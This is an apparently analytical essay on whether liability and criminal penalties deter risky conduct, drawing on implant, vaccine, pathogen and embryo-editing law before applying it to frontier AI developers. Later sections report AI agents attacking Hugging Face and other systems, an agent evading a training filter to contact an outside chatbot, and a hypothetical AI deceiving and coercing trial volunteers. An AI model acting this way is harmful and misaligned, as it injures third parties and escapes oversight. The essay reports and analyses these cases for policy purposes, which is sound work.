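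In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It protects suppliers of implant materials from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material itself is not defective. Suppliers invoked it in five cases over the next 18 years and won all five. American firms' implant patents recovered relative to patents for other devices within four or five years of the Act's passage.

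Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers insurance and guarantees. Patenting returned to its old level without the burst of extra patents that should have followed if inventors had only postponed their ideas in the 1990s.

The Act gave suppliers a reason to return, but it also left injured patients dependent on whatever the implant maker could pay, which might be very little after a bankruptcy like Vitek's.

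### When liability encourages research

Liability can also increase research, because a company that pays for injuries has a reason to invent a safer product. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. The average level of liability in their sample raised research intensity (research spending relative to the firm's size) by 15%.

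Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers of the 1980s with one another. Firms that make complicated products might spend more on both research and liability insurance, which would make it look as if liability had caused the research. Viscusi and Moore did find that liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were trying to make their products safer.

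The implant suppliers fit the upper end of this pattern. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its revenue from the jaw implants, and it could not have recovered that money by improving the plastic, because it had no control over how Vitek used it. A device maker whose liability equals 2% of sales could recover the cost of a safer design. If a $1 million redesign would halve liability costs of $4 million a year, it pays for itself in six months.

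An earlier study by Galasso and Luo supports the idea that liability can encourage invention. In American states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability, inventors patented fewer medical devices. Doctors who face fewer lawsuits have less reason to pay for equipment that prevents injuries, so companies have less reason to invent it.

Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, examined lawsuits against the device makers themselves. Defendants introduced fewer new products afterwards, and so did other firms selling the same kind of device. But they found no decline in new products among other kinds of device and no slowdown in patenting. The damage after Vitek's bankruptcy probably spread much further because many different implants depended on the same few suppliers.

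### Vaccine makers before and after 1986

Vaccine makers also left the market in the 1980s, when parents sued them over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. By the end of 1984, only one company was still distributing the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in the United States, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. The California Supreme Court noted in 1988 that the price of a dose had risen from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, $8 of which went into an insurance reserve.

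The supply of a useful vaccine therefore fell, and nothing safer was ready to replace it. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The Act limits drug companies' liability and compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. A tax on each dose funds the compensation. Unlike the law on implant materials, the Act gave victims another source of money when it restricted their right to sue.

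The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable: the 1986 scheme, a recommendation that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B, and coverage of flu vaccination by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Galasso and Luo report that she found the policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. Because the other two policies raised demand, it is not possible to tell from the combined figure how much of the increase came from reducing liability.

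### Prison terms for handling dangerous pathogens

In 1995, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial collection. No law prohibited this, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to the registration of laboratories that shipped or received certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*).

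Far stricter rules followed the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 set a prison term of up to ten years for possessing a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. It also barred some people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing select agents. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories to register the agents they held and introduced background checks and inspections. Because these laws combined a criminal penalty with a licensing system, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

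Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, counted scientific papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. The numbers of papers, authors and participating institutions all increased. Much of the useful work in this field is also dangerous, since scientists often have to handle a pathogen to develop a vaccine against it, so useful and dangerous work grew together. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people to work with select agents at over 400 facilities.

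The laws may still have slowed the field's growth, since the increase coincided with a large rise in government research funding. The National Institutes of Health spent $53 million on biodefence in fiscal year 2001 and requested $1.8 billion for 2006.

Dias and colleagues therefore also compared the number of papers with the money spent. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The figures are from Morse, except for the percentage changes in the last column, which have been added here.

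| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But research on the bacterium that is not a select agent also became more expensive. If papers per $1 million had fallen by the same 35% for anthrax and Ebola, scientists would have published about 11 on anthrax and 9 on Ebola. They published 3 and 6, so there is still a gap, but for Ebola it is much smaller than the reported cost increase suggests.

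The funding boom could explain part of that gap. Suppose a field's annual budget rises from $10 million to $100 million and its annual output rises from 100 papers to 400. The number of papers per $1 million then falls from 10 to 4 without any new law. New laboratories take years to produce results, and the best projects probably had money already. *Klebsiella* is a poor control for the funding boom because it was not at the centre of the effort against bioterrorism.

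Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive, and universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to research grants. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and helped design the original rules, so he is not neutral, but his objections are reasonable.

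Other evidence suggests that the rules did slow research. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Most of the scientists Dias and colleagues interviewed saw more collaboration after 2002, but nearly all complained about paperwork. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators still agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

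Dias and colleagues also found that authors left select agent research at a higher rate after 2002, while the rate for *Klebsiella* research did not rise. Morse suggests that many may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and changed fields. American scientists also wrote fewer joint papers with foreign colleagues in the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, where the controls should have mattered least. Either scientists were avoiding work that the law barely restricted, which would be a chilling effect, or something other than the law caused the decline.

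Some laboratories destroyed their samples in response to the select agent and toxin list. *Destruction of Microbial Collections in Response to Select Agent and Toxin List* (Casadevall and Imperiale, 2010) confirmed at least 13 cases with a questionnaire. *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (KUNC, 2011) reports that old samples can become useful unexpectedly, and that large collections of flu viruses helped researchers understand a later pandemic strain. Imperiale told KUNC that the survey could not show how widespread the destruction was. Morse notes that some collections might have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

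It is even harder to say whether the laws made an attack less likely. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of possible thefts, losses or releases, and none concerned a theft. The only confirmed loss occurred during shipping, and the FBI concluded that the sample had been destroyed. But there are no comparable records from before the laws. The spores in the 2001 letters seem to have come from a federal laboratory, so barring outsiders would not have been enough. Anyone with some microbiological training can also collect many of the listed agents from nature.

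### The scientist who reported missing vials

In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told his laboratory's safety officer that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. His report set off a terrorism alert, and television stations across the country showed police leading him away in handcuffs.

The government eventually charged Butler with 69 offences. Malakoff (2004), in *Butler Gambles on Appeal*, reports that the jury acquitted him of the central charge, lying to investigators, and of most charges involving plague. It convicted him on 44 financial charges over payments for clinical trials and three export charges over a mislabelled package of bacteria.

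Butler received two years in prison and a $15,000 fine, and had to repay $38,675 to his university (Tanne, 2004, *Infectious diseases expert sentenced to prison and fined*). The judge could have imposed nine years. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence (Miller, *Thomas Butler loses appeal*).

The Butler case provides little evidence about the penalties in the new pathogen laws, although people often mention it alongside them. The Scientist's *Of Cuffs and Custodians* notes that the first indictment did not accuse Butler of breaking the new select agent rules. Those rules took effect only in February 2003, after he reported the vials missing.

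A prosecution can still frighten people who don't know which law it relied on. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the US attorney general that Butler's case might discourage scientists from bioterrorism research. At least two prominent scientists publicly gave up work on select agents, but they blamed the new legal requirements. New authors kept entering the field after 2002, so any deterrent effect was too small to outweigh the attraction of the new funding.

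The effect on reporting could be more serious. Butler himself told the university about the missing vials. A scientist who saw what happened to him might search for a missing sample, or correct the inventory, and tell nobody. Counts of papers would not show this, and the possibility makes the absence of theft reports after 2004 slightly less reassuring.

### One conviction for editing embryos

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. The editing was heritable, meaning the children could pass the changes on to their own children. Doctors already had safer ways to protect a baby from a father's HIV infection, so the experiment offered little benefit for the risk of unintended genetic changes.

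In December 2019, a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. That offence applies to people without a medical licence, so it might not have covered a licensed doctor who did the same thing. China closed this gap by amending its criminal law, effective March 2021. Anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal now faces up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, and up to seven if they are especially serious. Scientists can still edit embryos in the laboratory, so the law may deter implantation, the most dangerous step, without stopping basic research.

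Nobody has publicly reported another birth from embryo editing since He Jiankui's conviction. That is consistent with deterrence, but would not be surprising without it. Scientists first reported editing human embryos in 2015, so there had been one known project leading to births in roughly four years. If such projects had continued at that rate, the chance of seeing none in the almost seven years since the sentence would be about 18%. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one project every two years or so.

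He himself spent part of that time in prison, so incapacitation explains why he did not continue at first. Other scientists had good reasons to hold back even if they did not fear prison. Researchers around the world condemned the experiment within days, and anyone who repeated it could expect to lose colleagues, grants and a university post. Prison in China can hardly explain why the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov held back. In 2019, before He's conviction, Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he did not go ahead.

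Secrecy weakens the evidence further. He Jiankui hid the pregnancies from the public and announced the births himself. After his conviction, anyone who repeated the experiment would have much more reason to keep quiet, and the parents might also want privacy. The prosecution could therefore have reduced the number of announcements without reducing the number of attempts.

Interest in editing embryos has also returned elsewhere. In 2025, two American startups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to work on heritable editing to prevent disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would establish whether the technique was safe before trying it in people. One conviction in China did not keep American investors away, but the founding of these companies does not prove that penalties have failed to deter anyone, because laboratory research is legal and neither company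 had announced a pregnancy.

### Work that moves abroad

American companies cannot get permission to implant an edited embryo, because since late 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for such trials. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company Preventive had looked for places that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. Moving the work there would not reduce the risk to the children, and it would make the work harder for American regulators to check.

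Fertility doctors have already moved a related procedure abroad. John Zhang, who ran a clinic in New York, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. The mother carried the mutation that caused it in her mitochondria, small structures in the cell that have their own DNA. Zhang's team moved the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilized it with the father's sperm. They created the embryo in New York but transferred it to the mother in Mexico. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

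In August 2017, more than a year after the child was born, the FDA told Zhang that such work was illegal in the United States without its permission and that he had not been allowed to export the embryo.

Zhang moved only the last step and kept his laboratory and staff in New York, and a frozen embryo is easy to transport. By contrast, an implant maker that lost its supplier would have had to find a new material and repeat the testing, and a laboratory that works with live anthrax needs an expensive secure building wherever it goes. Displacement is therefore a bigger danger for a law that forbids one short, portable step than for a law that regulates a large facility.

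## Carrying the evidence over to frontier AI

Researchers do not seem to have measured yet how penalties change the way frontier AI developers train or release models, so legislators have to rely on evidence from other fields. They can expect an effect found among drivers, builders or implant makers to appear in AI if the same mechanism would operate there and the conditions it depends on exist.

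Plants polluted more after the *Bestfoods* ruling because preventing pollution now saved their parent companies less money. That mechanism could operate in any company that cares about profit, but only if the company controls the danger, someone can trace the harm to it, and it can pay. The developer of a chatbot that gives a user dangerous advice roughly meets these conditions, since it trained the chatbot and the conversation is on record. But if a criminal uses a freely downloadable model to rob a bank's customers, the customers may never learn which model it was.

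Liability reduces total harm by less when a condition it depends on is often missing. Suppose a liability law reduces harm by 20% where victims can trace the harm to its source and has no effect where they can't. If victims can trace 80% of the harm from toxic waste but only 25% of the harm from AI, the same law reduces total harm by 16% for toxic waste and 5% for AI.

### Drivers, builders, implant makers and AI developers

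| | Drivers | Building firms | Implant makers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Millions | Thousands | Many makers, few suppliers | About five |
| Gain from the risky choice | An easier trip home | Lower costs on a project | Sales of a device (for suppliers, almost nothing) | Possibly billions of dollars and a lead over rivals |
| Chance of detection | Very low on any one trip | High after a death, lower for a hazard | High once devices fail, perhaps years later | High for a huge training run, low for a dangerous capability |
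| Ability to pay | Limited | Good for large builders, poor for small ones | Poor for Vitek, good for DuPont | Good for ordinary harm, hopeless for a catastrophe |
| Ability to relocate | Almost none | None, but subcontractors can take over dangerous work | Costly for makers, while suppliers can just stop selling | Hard for data centres, easier for staff and models |
| Can they foresee the harm? | Yes | Yes for falls, less so for explosions | Only partly | The type of harm, but often not the particular failure |

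Frontier AI has few developers, which makes deterrence easier. A regulator with 50 inspectors could assign ten to each of five companies, while Korea's labour ministry has to monitor workplaces across a whole country. Developers such as OpenAI and Google also have good lawyers, so they are likely to understand the laws that apply to them. In one survey, about four in ten Korean companies did not understand the law that could send their executives to prison.

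Good legal advice can also weaken a penalty's deterrent effect. British drivers seem to have overestimated their chance of getting caught after the 1967 drink-driving law, which saved lives for a few years. A developer's lawyers would probably work out the real odds much sooner, so publicizing a severe law that nobody enforces would deter developers less.

Competition raises the gain from taking risks. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warns that one company's careless practices can weaken its competitors' incentives to be careful. OpenAI may already have faced this pressure. Lawsuits allege that it compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before Google's Gemini, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026), though no court has tested that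 claim. If a one-day lead is worth that much to a developer, a small fine for skipping tests won't change its decision.

An executive may also believe that rivals will go ahead whatever he does. This belief weakens his moral reason to hold back more than it weakens the deterrent effect of a penalty. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous system, holding back removes only a tenth of the danger, but it still spares his company the whole penalty. He loses market share by waiting, though less if the same penalty also makes his competitors wait. A penalty could therefore deter more than its size suggests if it covers all the leading developers, and less if it covers only those in a single country.

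The implant case is a poor guide to how AI developers would react to lawsuits. DuPont could stop selling plastic for jaw implants because it earned almost nothing from those sales, but a company such as Anthropic has no other business to rely on. Insurers are closer to DuPont's position, because a single AI claim could cost them far more than they earn from the policy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that by April 2026, American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies.

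### Paying in advance for a catastrophe

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains his plan to make liability work even for catastrophes that no developer could pay for. In one of his examples, a developer has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is $50 billion. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American regulators use, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. The expected loss to the world is larger than the developer's expected gain, yet releasing the system is still an excellent bet for the developer.

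Weil's plan has two parts. The first is to treat frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability. Like Shavell, Weil objects that courts applying negligence consider how carefully people act but rarely whether they should act at all. In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he predicts that courts would ask whether a developer had followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system.

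The second part of Weil's proposal is punitive damages for smaller harms that could have been much worse. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. A few hundred of them fall ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but not the risk the developer took by releasing a system that would deceive people to reach its goal. The developer could not have been sure that the first failure would be so limited. Weil would have the court estimate how likely an uninsurable disaster was at the time of release and add punitive damages for that risk.

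In its simplest form, the calculation is

punitive damages per case = p × H / n

where p is the chance of the uninsurable harm, H is its size, and n is the number of smaller cases in which the developer can expect to pay. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people is an expected loss of $1 billion at $10 million a life. If the developer can expect two smaller cases, each should carry $500 million in punitive damages.

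The punitive damages quickly become too large to pay. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction raises them to $40.5 billion per case, while Weil says insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. His plan makes developers pay for moderate risks of catastrophe, but for larger risks they would lack the money to pay, which is the problem the plan was meant to solve.

Juries would also have to estimate a risk on which experts disagree enormously. Weil replies that juries' errors matter little as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That is true only if developers can pay every award. Suppose the right award is $50 billion, and juries award nothing half the time and $100 billion the other half. A developer worth $60 billion then expects to pay only $30 billion.

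Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance. A developer that dismisses the danger would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. This would work only if insurers returned to a market that many are leaving.

American courts are unlikely to adopt the plan on their own. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks changing that would probably take legislation. He also doubts that courts would treat software as abnormally dangerous unless they were persuaded of the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill for strict liability.

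### Removing the warnings but not the danger

Developers might respond to Weil's plan by preventing the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, a developer could train its system never to deceive volunteers in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. That would stop the lawsuits and remove the warning they provided.

Weil accepts that this could happen. His main answer is to make punitive damages highest where the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Developers would then have the strongest reason to fix faults that could cause a disaster. He adds that the plan needs few incidents to work, and possibly none, because developers would take care as long as they expected to pay damages if one happened.

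Weil's proposal to attach punitive damages to smaller harms works for catastrophes that share a cause with those harms. If a system would behave perfectly until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage, there would be no smaller cases to attach the damages to, and Weil agrees that other policies would have to deal with that danger. The proposal also does little about concealment, because a developer pays no damages for an incident it hides, and larger punitive damages increase what it gains by hiding one.

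### When it pays not to look

Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks this problem affects liability in general. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), he argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If a test reveals a danger, future victims can use the result as evidence that the model caused their injury. The result also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

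Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. If the developer never tests for it, victims can prove their case 30% of the time. If the developer tests, it can halve the risk, but victims can use its test records to win 90% of the time and collect double damages.

| | Expected harm | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| No test | $20 million | $6 million |
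| Test, and the danger falls by half | $10 million | $18 million |
| Test, and the danger falls by 90% | $2 million | $3.6 million |

Testing is financially worthwhile if the developer can nearly eliminate the flaw. If the developer can only halve the danger, testing makes people safer but triples the damages the developer expects to pay. Liability therefore most discourages research into problems that nobody knows how to fix, which include some of the gravest risks from AI.

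Strict liability would not solve this, according to Ramakrishnan, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury. Suppose a developer must choose between publishing a model for anyone to download and offering access through its own servers, which can log how people use it. If someone uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, victims will struggle to show which model was responsible. The developer may therefore face less liability if it publishes the model, even though that is the more dangerous option. Under negligence, the developer at least risks a jury finding that choice careless.

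Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's claim that the decision to release a system can't count as negligence. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

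Either form of liability can make a developer in financial trouble more reckless. For example, a company worth $100 billion that expects to owe $120 billion for a disaster it caused will go bankrupt if it does nothing. If it rushes out another dangerous model with a 50% chance of earning $60 billion, it may survive, and a second disaster would cost it nothing more because it was going bankrupt anyway.

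Legislators could correct some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they fail to look for harm, disclose it, or hire independent investigators. Directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. But he doubts that these changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature, but he has since changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

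His argument about hidden risks is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much lawsuits have reduced AI research. Developers do disclose some embarrassing findings, such as Anthropic's announcement in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organizations' systems. Nobody outside the companies can say how many others they have withheld. Lawsuits can also reveal information, since a victim who has to prove negligence has a reason to investigate how the developer tested its model.

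Regulation would help with another weakness of liability. Safety research is partly a public good, meaning that other developers benefit from it without paying. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a strong supporter of liability concedes that liability alone can't make companies do enough safety research.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Regulators can also make things worse if they set a safety standard too low and apply it to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a mathematical model of two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to safety level β₀. A specialist, such as a company that makes medical software, adapts the system and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue:

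developer's profit = δ × r × β₁ − c₀ × β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × β₁ − c₁ × (β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine what safety costs each firm. Either firm can opt out if it would lose money. In the table, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the firms split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
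|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer spends money on safety because a safer product earns more. Once the specialist has to reach 0.49, the developer can spend nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist, which is still barely profitable. The final product is slightly less safe than without the rule.

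Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard reduces safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The reduction tends to be larger when the developer's share is larger. But a standard can't reduce safety if it is at least as high as the level the firms would have reached without it. Strict enough standards for both firms can also raise both firms' profits, because each can then rely on the other to meet its standard.

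The result depends on the strong assumptions that each firm knows the other's costs, nobody breaks the rule, and there is only one developer, with no rivals to race against. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders. It therefore can't be used to predict whether a penalty would deter anyone, but it gives regulators a reason to find out how safe products already are before setting a minimum, and to check afterwards whether developers have cut their own safety work.

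### After the chatbot lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Within days the company said it would add parental controls, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI To Expand Crisis Support, Add Parental Controls*. In May 2026 it added a feature that lets the chatbot contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions, according to Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*.

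The timing suggests the lawsuit at least sped up the parental controls. But OpenAI was already changing its product. It said GPT-5, launched earlier that month, improved safety by more than 25% over GPT-4o. Crediting the lawsuit with every later improvement could repeat the mistake that critics found in the study of Proposition 8, where crime had begun to fall before the law passed.

It is also unclear how much the new controls help. Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026, complaining that the controls are optional and send alerts only in limited circumstances, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit over a death in April 2026, months after the controls were introduced. The family says ChatGPT never alerted them. One more lawsuit can't show whether such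 deaths have become rarer, because families are more likely to sue once they have heard of other cases.

An optional control costs a company little and gives its lawyers evidence to show a jury. Korean builders seem to have produced a lot of paperwork for the same reason. OpenAI cited its testing and safeguards in its defence against the Raines. It also blamed Adam's death on his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

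By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, and Google had agreed in January to settle five others. Settlements compensate families, but other developers can't learn from them what a court would have awarded.

A company may also react strongly to a small legal loss. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) reports that Air Canada suspended its chatbot completely after it had to refund a customer US$482 in a dispute over the chatbot. The refund is very unlikely to have been the reason, but the airline may have feared legal costs, further claims or more bad publicity.

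Some legal risks seem to have had little lasting effect on AI companies. American states generally restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, and early chatbots tended to refuse requests for legal advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 models released since 2023 and found that popular newer ones refuse less often. This is the closest thing to an empirical study of how AI companies respond to legal risk. The result is consistent with research on ordinary crime, which finds that a rule deters little when punishment is unlikely, but it doesn't establish why the newer models refuse less. Developers may have decided that better models give safer advice, or that customers dislike refusals.

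*Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American federal court opinions about AI, helps explain why developers might not fear the courts. It found that most disputes were between companies, usually over intellectual property or consumer protection, and that several known kinds of AI harm rarely appeared. Judges often dismissed claims on procedural grounds, such as an agreement to use private arbitration, before considering the harm. The study covers only federal opinions, so it leaves out cases that settled early and cases in state courts, including many of the suits over ChatGPT.

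### Why developers paused training

OpenAI and Anthropic took more expensive steps in the summer of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. After break-ins by its own models, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

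Liability is not the obvious explanation for OpenAI's pause. Hugging Face did not sue, and a $1 million fine under the new state laws, if they applied at all, would have cost OpenAI far less than a two-week delay. But OpenAI's lawyers could still have worried about a lawsuit from the next victim, because a company that carries on unchanged after such an incident looks reckless to a jury.

Regulators may have mattered more. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had begun investigating the leading AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The companies also had customers and investors to reassure, and employees who could resign. Their executives may simply have been alarmed. A developer that can't control its agents also has a practical reason to stop and repair the system, even without outside pressure.

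OpenAI paused again in September, and news outlets gave different reasons. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had evaded a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. That probably left nobody with an injury to sue over, so this account would suggest that OpenAI acted out of concern for safety or fear of something worse. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, which would make government pressure a more likely explanation.

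To tell these motives apart, researchers could look for the following patterns.

| Possible motive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Liability | Developers change the products that a court ruling has exposed to lawsuits and leave similar products alone |
| Reputation | Changes follow press coverage, even of incidents that nobody can sue over |
| Regulators | Changes follow official inquiries, including ones the public doesn't know about |
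| Staff | Changes follow resignations or internal protests, and go furthest where employees can most easily leave |
| Sincere concern | Developers make costly changes before anyone outside knows about the problem |

The best opportunity would be a court ruling that made developers liable for one kind of harm, such as encouraging self-harm, but not for another, such as bad medical advice. Researchers could run the same test conversations on models released before and after the ruling, much as the audit of legal advice did. If answers about self-harm improved much more than medical answers, liability would be a likely cause. Publicity could also explain the difference unless the press had covered both harms about equally.

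Even then, the study would cover only about five leading developers, too few for a simple count of those that improved to be statistically significant. Internal documents might reveal more. The suits against OpenAI could bring such documents into court, as the suits against DuPont did, unless the parties settle first.

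## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a penalty

Evidence about deterrence can't by itself tell a legislature whether to adopt a penalty. The full argument for one has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Penalties of this kind have reduced risky conduct.
2. They would have the same effect on the technology in question.
3. The harm they prevented would exceed their cost.
4. No gentler measure would do as well.
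5. The penalty is therefore justified.

To show that a penalty has worked, its supporters need studies of the same kind of penalty on the same kind of offender. This evidence is weakest for prison terms for executives, because the closest test, in Korea, produced no clear fall in deaths. Supporters of prison terms can't rely on the finding that liability reduced toxic pollution, because damages threaten a company's money rather than a person's freedom.

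The results apply to AI only if penalties work through the same mechanism there. Opponents of a penalty can reply that nobody has measured how penalties affect frontier AI developers, and that liability does little when victims can't trace the harm to its source.

Comparing the harm a penalty prevents with its cost requires three numbers: the risk without the penalty, the share of that risk the penalty removes, and the cost of the penalty, including the value of any useful work it stops. Nobody has a record from which to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

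To rule out gentler measures, policymakers need to compare the penalty with each of them, not just with doing nothing. Frequent inspections, for example, might prevent more harm for less money. But an inspector who can't impose any sanction is easy to ignore, so the choice is often between mild and severe penalties.

Even if all four premises are true, the penalty is justified only if it is also fair to the people it punishes. Jailing a randomly chosen executive after every accident might deter carelessness very well, but hardly anyone would think it justified.

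### How much a penalty has to achieve

Regulators who can't estimate a rule's benefits sometimes calculate how large the benefits would have to be, and then judge whether that is plausible. This is a break-even analysis. For a penalty that makes a disaster less likely,

required cut in risk = C / (p × H)

where C is the penalty's yearly cost, p is the yearly chance of the disaster without the penalty, and H is the harm the disaster would do. Suppose the penalty costs $2 billion a year and the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm.

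| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm per year | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | 2% |
| 1% | $10 billion | 20% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | None is enough |

At 0.1%, even a penalty that removed the whole risk would save only $1 billion a year, half of what it costs.

Uncertainty about the risk can therefore matter more than uncertainty about deterrence. Most of the effects researchers found for civil liability lie between 5% and 30%. A penalty that cut the risk of an AI disaster by 5% would break even if the yearly chance of disaster were 4%, and one that cut it by 30% would break even at about 0.7%. Above 4%, even a weak deterrent in this range is worthwhile, and below 0.7% even a strong one is not, so better research on deterrence would change the decision only if the risk lies between those figures. They differ by a factor of about six, while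 expert estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more.

The argument that a high risk makes even a weak deterrent worth having assumes that the penalty does at least some good. If the penalty led developers to hide problems, it could raise the risk instead, and the same proportional increase does more damage when the risk is already high. At a 10% yearly chance of disaster, raising the risk by a fiftieth, to 10.2%, would add $2 billion a year in expected harm, as much as the penalty itself costs.

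A legislator who can't choose between the three estimates in the table might treat them as equally likely and use the average, 3.7%. The penalty would need to cut the risk by only about 5%. But the average depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, 10%. Without it, the average falls to 0.55% and the required cut rises to 36%, so the legislator still has to decide whether to take that estimate seriously.

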